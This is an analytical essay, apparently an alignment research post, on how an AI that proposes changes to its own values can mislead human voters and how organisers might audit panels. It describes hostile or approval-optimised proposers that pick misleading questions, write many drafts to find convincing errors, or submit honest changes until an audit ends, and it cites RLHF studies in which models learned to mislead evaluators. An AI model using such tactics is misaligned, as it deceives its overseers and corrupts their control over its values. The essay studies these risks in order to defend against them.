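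Estimating *e* also requires correct answers to compare people's answers with. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no such answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which would provide some information about ε if the distribution is known. Another was to increase ε until progress stops and then reduce it a little. This method chooses how much error to guard against based on how much caution the work can tolerate, so it does not measure how often people are wrong.

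A guarantee that doesn't depend on the natural distribution would be better. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) separates guarantees about average error over a distribution of tasks from guarantees that hold for every false claim, whatever the AI does. Zhang and colleagues want the stronger, second kind because an AI's answers can influence which questions come next. In their example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its *J* requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check will find it with probability at least 1/*J*, however the AI arranged the schedule.

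The equivalent for a vote is an accuracy above one half on every question that the proposer could submit. Selecting the questions could then not make a large majority unreliable, even with an unlimited *K*. This condition is demanding for voters. The conference organiser has records to check against, and Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements with definite, decidable truth values. The claim that the welfare change would delay fewer than one request in a hundred is decidable, because someone could test it on a random sample of requests, but she could not look up whether those delays would wrong the users.

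### Four proposers with the same list

A proposer's effect on voters' accuracy depends on both its rule for choosing and how strongly it selects. Suppose a list has 100 candidate changes, 50 good and 50 bad, and the majority would judge 40 of each correctly on first impression. Then 50 candidates look good to most people, and 40 of those are good. The other 50 look bad, including 10 good ones. The table shows what four proposers might submit from this list and what would happen if people voted on first impression.

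| Proposer | Submits | Voters approve | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits 50 at random | 25 good, 25 bad | 20 good, 5 bad | 80% |
| Filters for likely approval | 40 good, 10 bad | 40 good, 10 bad | 80% |
| Is hostile | 10 bad | 10 bad | 0% |
| Honestly disagrees with people | 8 good, 2 bad | none | 20% |

**Random submission** doesn't change the voters' accuracy, and on average they stop 20 of the 25 bad changes. This works only if the list is fair. If the proposer wrote all 100 candidates to suit what people like, drawing from them at random doesn't remove that bias.

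An AI might filter its proposals without any bad motive. It might test each idea on a simulated panel and drop those the panel rejects, to avoid wasting people's time. If its developer rewards it for approved proposals, it might also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Even careful voters then approve all 50 submissions. The majority is still right 80% of the time, as with random submission, but its accuracy on bad changes drops from 80% to zero.

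The same 40 good and 10 bad changes pass as if all 100 had gone to a vote, so the filter hasn't made the outcome worse in this example. But an organiser might count the same check twice, reasoning that 80% of the submissions are good and that voters then judge 80% of them correctly. On that reasoning, 32 good changes and 2 bad ones would pass, and about 94% of approved changes would be good. The true figure is 80%, because the filter has already applied the voters' judgement and the vote removes no more bad changes.

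The result also depends on candidates that the voters never see. If the proposer starts with 100 good ideas and 900 bad ones, and the majority would be right on 80% of each, then 80 good and 180 bad ideas survive the filter. The voters approve all 260, and more than two thirds of them are bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for AI agents that do safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that the resulting safety assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They don't measure this effect, but the arithmetic of the filter supports their argument, because the errors people would have noticed never reach them.

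**A hostile proposer** submits only the ten bad changes that look good, and the majority is wrong every time. The filter only predicts how people will vote, but the hostile proposer must also know which changes are bad. Dietrich notes that an observer can often see which answer the evidence suggests, but can't tell whether the evidence is misleading without knowing the correct answer. The organiser usually can't tell either, but a proposer that understands the consequences of a change much better than she does may be able to.

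She can't identify a hostile proposer from its ballot either. If it adds the 40 good changes that look good, its ballot is identical to the filter's. It could also submit good changes that look bad, such as a useful restriction on its own behaviour, so that the public votes them down.

**An honest dissenter** is an AI that submits a change only when it disagrees with what most people think. This is reasonable, because a vote is of little use when everyone already agrees. On a question with two answers, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. So if the AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with the majority, the majority's prior opinion is wrong on 80% of the questions the AI submits.

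A majority can be wrong more often than chance on the submitted questions even if people are very good judges overall. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the majority is right on 900 and the AI on 960. They disagree on 100, and the AI is right on 80 of those. If the AI submits only those 100 questions to a vote, the majority would be wrong on 80 of them, even though the AI didn't choose any question because it was misleading. Below-chance accuracy on the submitted questions is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad intent. In this case, voters who stick to their first impressions would do worse than voters who defer to the AI.

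A hostile proposer that relies on selection alone submits changes that people already like, while the honest dissenter submits changes that people would reject and then has to persuade them. An organiser could look for this difference by polling people before they read the proposer's case. But if a hostile proposer argues well, it could also submit bad changes that people dislike and persuade them, and the organiser could not tell the two apart from the poll. She would still need to know whether the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, and she can learn that only from questions that somebody has settled in another way.

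### What an approval implies

Dietrich shows that a yes vote from a very large group is nearly conclusive evidence that a change is good, provided that votes are independent and voters do better than chance on both good changes and bad ones. The choice of questions can break the second condition by filling the ballot with bad changes that people find attractive.

Suppose that a voter approves any good change on the ballot with probability 55% and any bad one with probability 65%. The good changes might be dull repairs, while the bad ones are there because they appeal to people. Bayes' rule tells us how to revise our opinion of a change after the vote:

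$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{approved})}{\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{good})}{\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{bad})}$$

With one voter, the last fraction is 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85. If good and bad changes are equally common on the ballot, her yes vote lowers the probability that the change is good from 50% to 46%. For larger panels, the binomial formula gives the probability that a majority approves.

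| Voters | Approve a good change | Approve a bad change | Good, if approved | Good, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 65 | 46 | 56 |
| 11 | 63 | 85 | 43 | 71 |
| 101 | 84 | 99.9 | 46 | 99 |

In every row, an approval makes the change less likely to be good. The effect is largest with 11 voters and smaller with 101, because a large panel approves nearly everything. As the panel grows further, it becomes nearly certain to approve any change, good or bad, so an approval barely moves the probability from 50%. But a rejection becomes very informative, because a panel of 101 is roughly 160 times as likely to reject a good change as a bad one. Almost all the changes it rejects are good.

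If 80% of the submitted changes are good, approval by the panel of eleven lowers the probability that a change is good to 75%. A developer who adopts an approved change will usually be right, but she would be right slightly more often if she picked a submission without holding a vote.

Let *a* again be accuracy on good changes and *b* accuracy on bad ones. A voter approves a good change with probability *a* and a bad one with probability 1 − *b*, so her approval is evidence for a change only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1. Here, *a* is 0.55 and *b* is 0.35, which add up to 0.9, so her approval is evidence against the change. The same test works for a majority of any size, as long as all the good changes are equally easy to judge and all the bad ones equally hard. With the filter, voters approve everything, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the sum is exactly 1. Approval is then no evidence either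 way, and 80% of the changes are good both before and after the vote.

Overall accuracy can also hide this problem. If 90% of submissions are good, the voters in the table are right 53% of the time, which is above chance, yet their approval of a change is still evidence against it.

The number of yes votes carries more information than the bare result. If *h* out of *n* voters say yes, the last fraction in Bayes' rule becomes

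$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.65}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.45}{0.35}\right)^{n-h}$$

Suppose again that good and bad changes are equally common. If 56 of 101 voters say yes, the change is good with probability 88%. If 66 say yes, the probability is only 10%, because the more popular changes are mostly bad. This calculation requires knowing the two approval rates. If voters instead approved good changes 65% of the time and bad ones 55%, a change with 66 yes votes would be good with probability 90%.

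## Measure voters' accuracy on the questions actually submitted

In the last example, 66 yes votes out of 101 counted either for a change or heavily against it, depending on how often voters approve good changes and how often they approve bad ones. The example used assumed rates, but an organiser has to measure them, and her results will depend on which questions she uses. Psychologists met the same problem when they studied whether people know how much they know.

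### Hand-picked questions and random ones

Researchers had long found that when people answered general-knowledge questions with two options and said how sure they were of each answer, they were right less often than they expected. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that this was partly due to how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising answers. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly picks New York, but few would ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

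They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 hand-picked general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students got 71.7% of the city questions right, but only 52.9% of the general-knowledge questions. Their average confidence differed much less, at 70.8% and 66.7%.

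To check whether city sizes were just an easier subject, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that had proved as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The students were as overconfident on these as on the general-knowledge questions. Someone who chooses 50 questions out of the 300 can therefore make the same students look well informed about German cities or barely better than chance.

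The students did not notice the difference. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates averaged about 25 for the hand-picked questions and 27 for the city questions, while the true figures were about 26 and 36. Warning half of the students about overconfidence did not improve their answers, and neither did offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne.

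The psychologist Peter Juslin made a similar comparison in 1994. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports that his participants got 62.8% of informally selected questions right and 76.2% of randomly sampled ones. To build a random set, researchers define a population, such as all countries, and draw the items to compare from it at random. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 130 data sets. People averaged 64% correct on the 95 selected sets and 72% on the 35 random ones, and their confidence averaged 73% on both.

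Critics had argued that selected questions produce overconfidence only because they are harder. Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of selected and unselected questions, with people getting 65% right on each, and still found 10 points of overconfidence on the selected questions against 5 on the others. Difficulty explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it. The dispute matters less for a vote, where the fall in accuracy is itself the problem.

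Nobody in these experiments was trying to make people fail, and average accuracy stayed above one half. Accuracy was well below chance in a survey by Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that promotes statistics about global development. Polling companies put twelve questions to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give four correct answers on average, but people averaged 2.2. About 15% got all twelve wrong, compared with fewer than 1% expected from guessing. Gapminder's *In all low-income countries across the world today, how many girls finish* reports that only 7% chose the right answer to a question about how many girls finish primary school in low-income countries.

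These results are good evidence that large majorities can share an error, but poor evidence of how often they do, because Gapminder chose the questions. It left a thirteenth question, on climate forecasts, out of the score because 87% of people got it right. Including that question would still leave the average below chance, at about 3.1 out of 13. But Gapminder has also searched on a much larger scale, explaining in its online quiz, *The Worldview Upgrader*, that it asked thousands of questions and identified the most common misconceptions. A proposer that wanted to fill a ballot with misleading questions could use the same method.

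The Overpopulation Project's *Can the book “Factfulness” be improved?* makes the related objection that the twelve questions, popularised by the 2018 book, favour good news. It suggests five others about environmental damage and inequality, and in all five the gloomiest option is correct. Gapminder blames low scores on an overdramatic picture of the world, but a person with that picture would do very well on these five. Ola Rosling, who co-wrote the book, offered to test such questions on the public. He also pointed out that when the gloomiest option is right, people who believe things are even worse will pick it and appear well informed.

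### Confidence follows the common answer

Voters may feel as sure about a misleading question as about one that most of them get right. Koriat tested this on 120 students at the University of Haifa, using 62 two-option questions that most of them got right and 62 that most got wrong, on subjects including geography, the lengths of lines and other people's preferences. He matched the two sets so that the majorities were about equally large. The students were right 69% of the time on the first set and 31% on the second, but their average confidence was 70% on both.

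On the misleading questions, students who gave the wrong answer were also more confident than those who gave the right one, by about 71% to 67%. On the other questions, those who gave the right answer were more confident. Koriat found the same pattern in all 16 experiments he compiled, including tests of memory and perception. His explanation is that people judge an answer by the considerations that come to mind, and feel confident when these agree. Since people tend to think of similar considerations, they feel confident in the popular answer whether or not it is right. If panellists think of the addict when they read the welfare proposal, everything that comes to mind would support it.

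This is a problem for schemes that give confident people more weight, which UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as worth testing. Weighting each answer by the average confidence in Koriat's experiment raises the correct share on ordinary questions from 69% to about 71%. On misleading questions, where the majority was already wrong, it lowers the correct share slightly, from 31% to about 30%.

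Koriat's data also give a rough idea of how common misleading questions are when researchers don't set out to include them. In three experiments, people predicted how most others would answer questions about their preferences, beliefs or attitudes, and most people were wrong on 10 of 60 preferences, 4 of 60 beliefs and 4 of 50 attitudes. If misleading questions were as common among proposed value changes, a proposer would need to make them only three to eight times as frequent to fill half the ballot. That assumption is very uncertain, since predicting what others think is a different task from judging what an AI should value.

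### An audit of the submitted questions

Someone who wants to know how well a panel judges a proposer's changes should test it on those changes. In the earlier example, where most questions on the ballot were misleading, an audit using ordinary questions would find that a panel of eleven is right 75% of the time, but the panel is right on only 29% of its actual ballot. The organiser should therefore draw the test questions at random from everything the proposer submitted in a given period, including changes that the proposer withdrew or the panel rejected. The proposer must not know which changes the organiser will draw, or it could take more care with those.

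The organiser should then mix in proposals that she already knows to be bad. UK AISI notes that people who check AI output may find nearly all of it fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. Planted proposals help with this. They could be changes that a developer adopted and later reversed, or changes that break a published commitment in a way that only careful reading reveals. They need the same format and quality of argument as the rest. The organiser should tell panellists beforehand that some proposals are tests, and she must make sure that approving one has no effect. She should also plant some good changes, because otherwise a panel that is suspicious of everything will get an excellent score.

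Somebody has already found the fault in a planted proposal, so a panel's record on such proposals probably overstates its accuracy. The panel might catch nearly all of them and still approve every bad change whose fault nobody has noticed. The most useful proposals to plant are therefore changes that an earlier panel approved and that turned out badly, provided the new panellists haven't heard of them.

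In a randomised experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI-generated than if it was labelled as a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Averaging the two cases would have hidden that the experts deferred to the AI only when the score was too harsh.

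For the same reason, the organiser should record false approvals and false rejections separately. She can then calculate the panel's accuracy on good changes, *a*, and on bad ones, *b*, which she needs to interpret an approval. She should also separate the results for planted changes from those for submitted ones. Suppose the panel gets 28 of 30 planted bad changes right but only 4 of 10 submitted ones. Its combined accuracy would be a reassuring 80%, mostly because she planted so many changes.

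Finally, a second panel with more time and information decides a random subset of the submitted changes again. Its members might have several weeks, advice from specialists and the power to order a trial on a few hundred requests. They should not know how the first panel voted, and they should work from material that the proposer did not write. The subset should be random because reviewing only the close votes would miss the worst errors. If accuracy on a question is 0.1, about nine voters in ten choose the wrong answer, and the result looks uncontroversial.

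### How many voters and how many questions

An audit needs enough voters to measure accuracy on one question, and enough questions to measure how often majorities go wrong. These are separate requirements. If *n* people drawn at random answer a question whose correct answer is known, the 95% margin of error for their accuracy is at most

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

For a margin of five percentage points, *n* must be 385. Gapminder quotes margins of 3.1 points for its samples of about 1,000 people and 4.5 for those of about 500, in line with this formula. With eleven people the margin is about 30 points, so the split of votes on a panel that size is weak evidence of how accurate similar people are. Even 385 people are not enough to tell whether a question is misleading if accuracy is close to one half. A result of 47% is compatible with anything from 42% to 52%.

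Asking more people about one question gives no information about the next one. To learn how often the majority errs, the organiser needs many questions, each decided only once by a panel of the usual size. If the majority errs on a share *x* of submitted questions, the chance that it errs on none of 60 randomly drawn ones is $(1-x)^{60}$, which is 5% when *x* is 4.9%. After 60 such questions without a majority error, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. The table shows how many error-free questions other bounds require.

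| Upper bound on the error rate | Audited questions, all without error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single error among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, and two errors raise it to about 10%.

The requirement is harder to meet when good and bad changes are counted separately. If 48 of the 60 audited changes are good and 12 are bad, a perfect record bounds the rate of false rejections among good changes at 6%. The rate of false approvals among bad changes could still be as high as 22%, because the panel has judged only 12 of them. Bounding both rates at 5% takes 59 changes of each kind. Planted proposals can supply the missing changes, but then the bound applies only to proposals of the kind planted.

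The same restriction applies to subject matter and panel size. If one submission in twenty concerns people's ability to correct the AI, a random sample of 60 will include about three of these, which is far too few to measure voters' accuracy on them. An organiser who worries most about these submissions has to sample them separately. A good record for panels of eleven also doesn't show that a panel of 1,001 would do well, since the larger panel could do worse if the questions are misleading.

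The number of questions submitted may be the tightest limit. A developer that puts twelve value changes a year to a vote would need five years to collect 60.

### Why a clean record expires

The 5% bound assumes that future questions come from the same source as the audited ones. This stops being true when the developer retrains the proposer, replaces it or changes its reward. The new proposer may write different proposals and choose among them differently, so the old sample may no longer represent what voters will see.

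The proposer may also learn from the votes which changes people approve. Suppose that 2% of its submissions are misleading and that the majority is wrong on exactly those. An audit of 60 submissions then has a 30% chance of finding no error. If the proposer later learns to make misleading questions 25 times as frequent, they will fill half of the next ballot, while the old audit still implies an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. This could happen without bad intent, through ordinary training in which the developer rewards the system for approvals. A proposer that did intend harm could submit 60 honest repairs first and wait for the audit to end.

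Voters' knowledge also changes over time. Gapminder reported that the share of Swedes who answered a question about vaccination correctly rose from 8% to 27% between two surveys. Accuracy could fall too, for example after a misleading news story or a popular film.

So the organiser should keep auditing and start a new count whenever the model or its training changes. If she audits five questions a month and the developer replaces the model every six months, she never audits more than 30 questions per model, which can at best show that the error rate is below about 10%. She can slow the proposer's learning by withholding vote counts and audit results from it, and by never reusing a planted proposal that it has seen. However, an honest proposer would then also learn less about what people want.

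### Questions with no answer key

This assumes that someone can tell which of the audited decisions were wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised the problem of missing answers in reply to Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025).

His objection to the audit is the most serious one. UK AISI's agenda avoids it by assuming that the quality of an AI's outputs is knowable in theory, which is reasonable for code but much less certain for values. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes do better, but this also depends on knowing the distribution of the questions, which he called hard. That is easy for a vote, because the organiser has the ballot and can sample from it. It is harder to establish whether the slower panel really knows better than the voters.

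Let *u* be the share of questions on which the original majority is wrong, *v* the share on which the slower panel is wrong, and *w* the share on which both are. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

$$D = u + v - 2w$$

The organiser observes only *D*. If the slower panel never errs, *D* equals *u*, the error rate she wants. Suppose instead that the voters are wrong on 20% of questions, and the slower panel corrects half of those errors, shares the rest and makes no others. Then *D* is 10%, and if she takes it for *u*, she will put the voters' error rate at half its true value. If the slower panel shared all of the voters' errors, *D* would be zero. Whenever the two groups disagree, at least one is wrong, so *u* and *v* must add up to at least *D*, but both groups can also be wrong when they agree.

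Roger Dearnaley, another reader of Irving's post, noted that tired or rushed people tend to make scattered mistakes, while manipulation can push people in a predictable direction. More time helps with scattered mistakes, but a majority vote among many people already cancels most of them. The slower panel may therefore help least with shared errors, which are the most important ones for the audit to find. This is the main reason to keep the proposer's text away from the panel.

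Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hans Rosling, Gapminder's co-founder, gave global health students five pairs of countries and asked which country in each pair had twice the child mortality of the other. According to Bergensia, the students did worse than guessing, and professors at his university did about as well as guessing. According to an extract from the Roslings' book *Factfulness* on Quick and Dirty Tips, a group of Nobel laureates and medical researchers had some of the worst results on the book's questions. Any of these people could have found the right answers in a table of statistics, so a slow panel that can look things up should do much better on facts.

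On the welfare proposal, the slower panel could look up or test part of the answer. It could run the changed assistant on past requests, count how often the assistant delays a harmless plan, and ask the affected users whether they were glad of the delay. If the first panel thought such delays would be rare and they turn out to be common, Irving's reply works well. But the panel must also decide whether delaying an adult's lawful plan for her own good wrongs her, which it can't look up or test. Given three weeks instead of twenty minutes, its members may just picture the same addict for longer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order of the cases swayed professional philosophers even after reflection.

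How much this matters depends on the standard the organiser chose before the vote. If the standard is respect for existing commitments, careful readers can check most decisions against a text. If it is what people would accept after a specified process of reflection, a slow panel that goes through that process provides a sample of the correct answers, with the usual sampling error, and Irving's reply is nearly sufficient. If it is moral truth, the whole society that supplies both panels may be mistaken, and the audit gives only a lower limit on their combined error.

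The organiser can run a few checks without an answer key. She can give one group the welfare proposal and another its mirror image, where the assistant already puts long-term welfare first and the proposal is to go back to respecting users' wishes. Leaving aside the disruption of switching, at most one of these changes can be an improvement. If both groups vote yes, at least one majority is wrong, and she has found a bias towards approval. Voters who all picture the addict would pass this test, because they would favour welfare in both versions. To detect this, she could recruit a second panel from people likely to picture something else, such as nurses who work nights.

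Dai had another worry, which applies even if the error rate is known to be small. He imagined replacing the judges with a device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Irving's rule lets one debater overturn a small share of the judges' answers. Dai suspected this would be enough to overturn every answer relevant to one particular program, since those are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. He wasn't sure how well the analogy held, but an organiser faces a similar problem. A 5% error rate may be tolerable for routine changes but disastrous if voters wrongly approve a change that stops people from correcting the AI. She should send every change of that sort to the slower panel and use random sampling for the rest.

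## Estimate what a persuasive one-sided case does to voters

Panellists usually read the proposer's reasons before voting on a value change, so the proposer can affect their accuracy through its arguments as well as through what it submits. A *one-sided case* argues for one answer with no opponent to reply. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and several teams have measured how often people accept wrong answers after hearing such a case.

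### How a search for approval finds convincing errors

Suppose the welfare change is bad, and a single draft of the case for it has one chance in six of being convincing. After a convincing draft, each voter's accuracy is 0.3, and after any other draft it is 0.7. A panel of 101 then approves the change almost exactly when the draft is convincing. If the proposer writes ten independent drafts and submits the most convincing one, the chance of a false approval is

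$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

Like a proposer that filters for likely approval, this one needs no intention to deceive anyone.

Extra drafts also help good changes. Suppose good changes are easier to argue for than bad ones, so that a single draft for a good change is convincing half the time. The table gives percentages for a ballot with equal numbers of good and bad changes.

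| Drafts written | Good change approved | Bad change approved | Good, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 75 |
| 5 | 97 | 60 | 62 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 84 | 54 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 97 | 51 |

An approval is fairly good evidence for a change when the proposer has only one draft, but almost worthless when the proposer can choose from twenty, because they can then find a convincing case for nearly anything.

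The errors are also shared, because everyone reads the same draft. If each of the 101 panellists read a separate draft picked at random, their average accuracy on the bad change would be 0.63, and the majority would reject it more than 99% of the time. Separate drafts would not help if the proposer chose each one as the best of ten, because average accuracy would then be 0.36.

Ten drafts from one AI system are unlikely to be fully independent, so 84% is probably too high for a real proposer with these odds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar kind of selection on people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with AI models, most of which were trying to persuade them. In some conditions, a second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would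 persuade best. With openly available models the researchers had tuned for conversation, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

Nobody had asked the selecting model to favour false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So the loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product of selecting for persuasion than the reason the selection worked.

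Training on human approval can apply the same pressure over many thousands of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Whatever earns high ratings becomes more common, including wrong answers that look right.

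### Which errors get past reviewers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and judging a value change seems a good example. On these tasks, they expect training on human ratings to concentrate an AI's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for.

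Bowkis and colleagues add that combining evidence can introduce errors even if each piece is sound. Ten papers that share an assumption support a conclusion less strongly than ten independent ones, and a reviewer may not notice the shared assumption. Similarly, the welfare proposal might offer ten reasons that all depend on one estimate of how often users regret their plans. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before that happens.

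Approval pressure could remove obvious errors or turn them into subtle ones, and the argument doesn't establish which. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If an AI makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, reviewers miss 8 + 16 = 24. If the pressure removes 70 of the obvious errors, reviewers miss 1 + 16 = 17 of the remaining 30, which is a larger share than before but fewer errors. If the pressure instead makes those 70 errors subtle, reviewers miss 1 + 72 = 73. Most of the remaining errors are subtle in both cases, but reviewers miss more errors than they would without the pressure only in the second.

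### What approval training did to evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first clear measurement of this effect on people by comparing how well human evaluators judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

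Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two different rewards, one that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and one that came from general ratings of chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the evaluators usually checked code. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that an evaluator accepted, and how often a majority of 101 evaluators would accept a wrong answer if every wrong answer were as convincing as the average one.

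| Task and reward | One evaluator, before | One evaluator, after | Majority of 101, before | Majority of 101, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 | 3 | 99.9 |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7 | 70.2 | 25 | over 99.9 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 | under 0.1 | 34 |

Evaluators' accuracy on wrong answers fell to 34.9% and 29.8% in the reading task, well below one half, and to 52.1% on programs. Training had made the model's errors more convincing but hardly less frequent. Accuracy might have been even lower in a yes-or-no vote, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, and some unsure evaluators might have accepted the wrong answer if they had had to choose.

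The majority figures depend heavily on the assumption that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Suppose instead that everyone accepts 65.1% of the wrong answers and nobody accepts the others. The average is the same, but a majority of any size now errs on 65.1% of them, not 99.9%. More generally, let *s* be the share of wrong answers that more than half of people accept. People accept at most all of the time on these and half of the time on the rest, so

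$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) \ge 0.651$$

and *s* is at least 30%. It could also be 100%. For a very large panel, an average of 65.1% is therefore compatible with false approvals on anything from 30% to 100% of wrong answers. The corresponding range before training, when the average was 41.0%, is 0% to 82%. Since these ranges overlap, the averages alone don't prove that majorities became less reliable. An organiser needs to know how people did on each question.

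Wen and colleagues also report evaluators' error rate across all answers, right and wrong. In the reading task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after training with the reward based on similar answers. If about half of the answers were right, evaluators' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones summed to only about 0.83 after training. Because this sum is below 1, an evaluator's approval would have been slight evidence against an answer.

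### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may account for much of the effect. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage. A model trained this way has little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

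Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used general ratings by switching to a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

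The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that shortened inputs are common outside the richest companies, and that real reviewers can't check a long document for every answer either. These are reasonable grounds for studying such a setup, but weak grounds for treating its results as typical of RLHF.

The critics seem right about factual questions whose answers a reward model can check. But rewarding a proposer for winning votes on values is closer to the flawed setup, because the reward depends on whether a change looks good to voters and never directly on whether it is good. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this. When they rewarded the model for correct answers, its accuracy improved and people's acceptance of its wrong answers rose much less. The critique also doesn't undermine the human judgements, since people did accept most of the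 wrong answers they read. An organiser should therefore treat 65% as a demonstrated possibility, not a forecast.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in simulated shopping advice. The paper measured what the model wrote, not how often people believed something false as a result.

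### Advisers that are usually right

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model was right only about half the time. A capable proposer would probably be right much more often, which gives voters good reason to trust it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to an AI's mistakes when people have good reason to trust it.

The participants were 106 English-speaking freelancers in the UK, who each received 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving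 a final estimate. Half of them also received research guidelines from GPT-4.

On average, people's confidence in the AI's answer rose after they read it and rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they noticed some warning signs. But their final answers were right 74% of the time without the guidelines and 73% with them, while accepting every answer from the AI would have scored 75%.

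This overall accuracy says little about whether they could stop a bad answer. Let *a* be their accuracy when the AI was right and *b* their accuracy when it was wrong. For the participants without guidelines,

$$0.75a + 0.25b = 0.74$$

so *b* could be above one half only if *a* was below 0.82. In other words, unless these people rejected at least 18% of the AI's correct answers, they accepted at least half of its wrong ones. If they accepted 90% of the correct answers, they caught only 26% of the wrong ones. A majority of people like this would do well on most proposals but might approve nearly every bad one.

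Independent research may have failed as a safeguard because most people could not find the relevant evidence. Several participants said they became more confident in the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the lines of research it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer. The same could happen to panellists who check the welfare proposal, confirm that long-term exhaustion is harmful and never look for data on how often the assistant would misjudge people.

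Earlier research seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who asked the model more were right less often. They suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This can work well when the person and the model have different knowledge, but it doesn't protect people on questions that only the AI understands.

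### Track records and feedback

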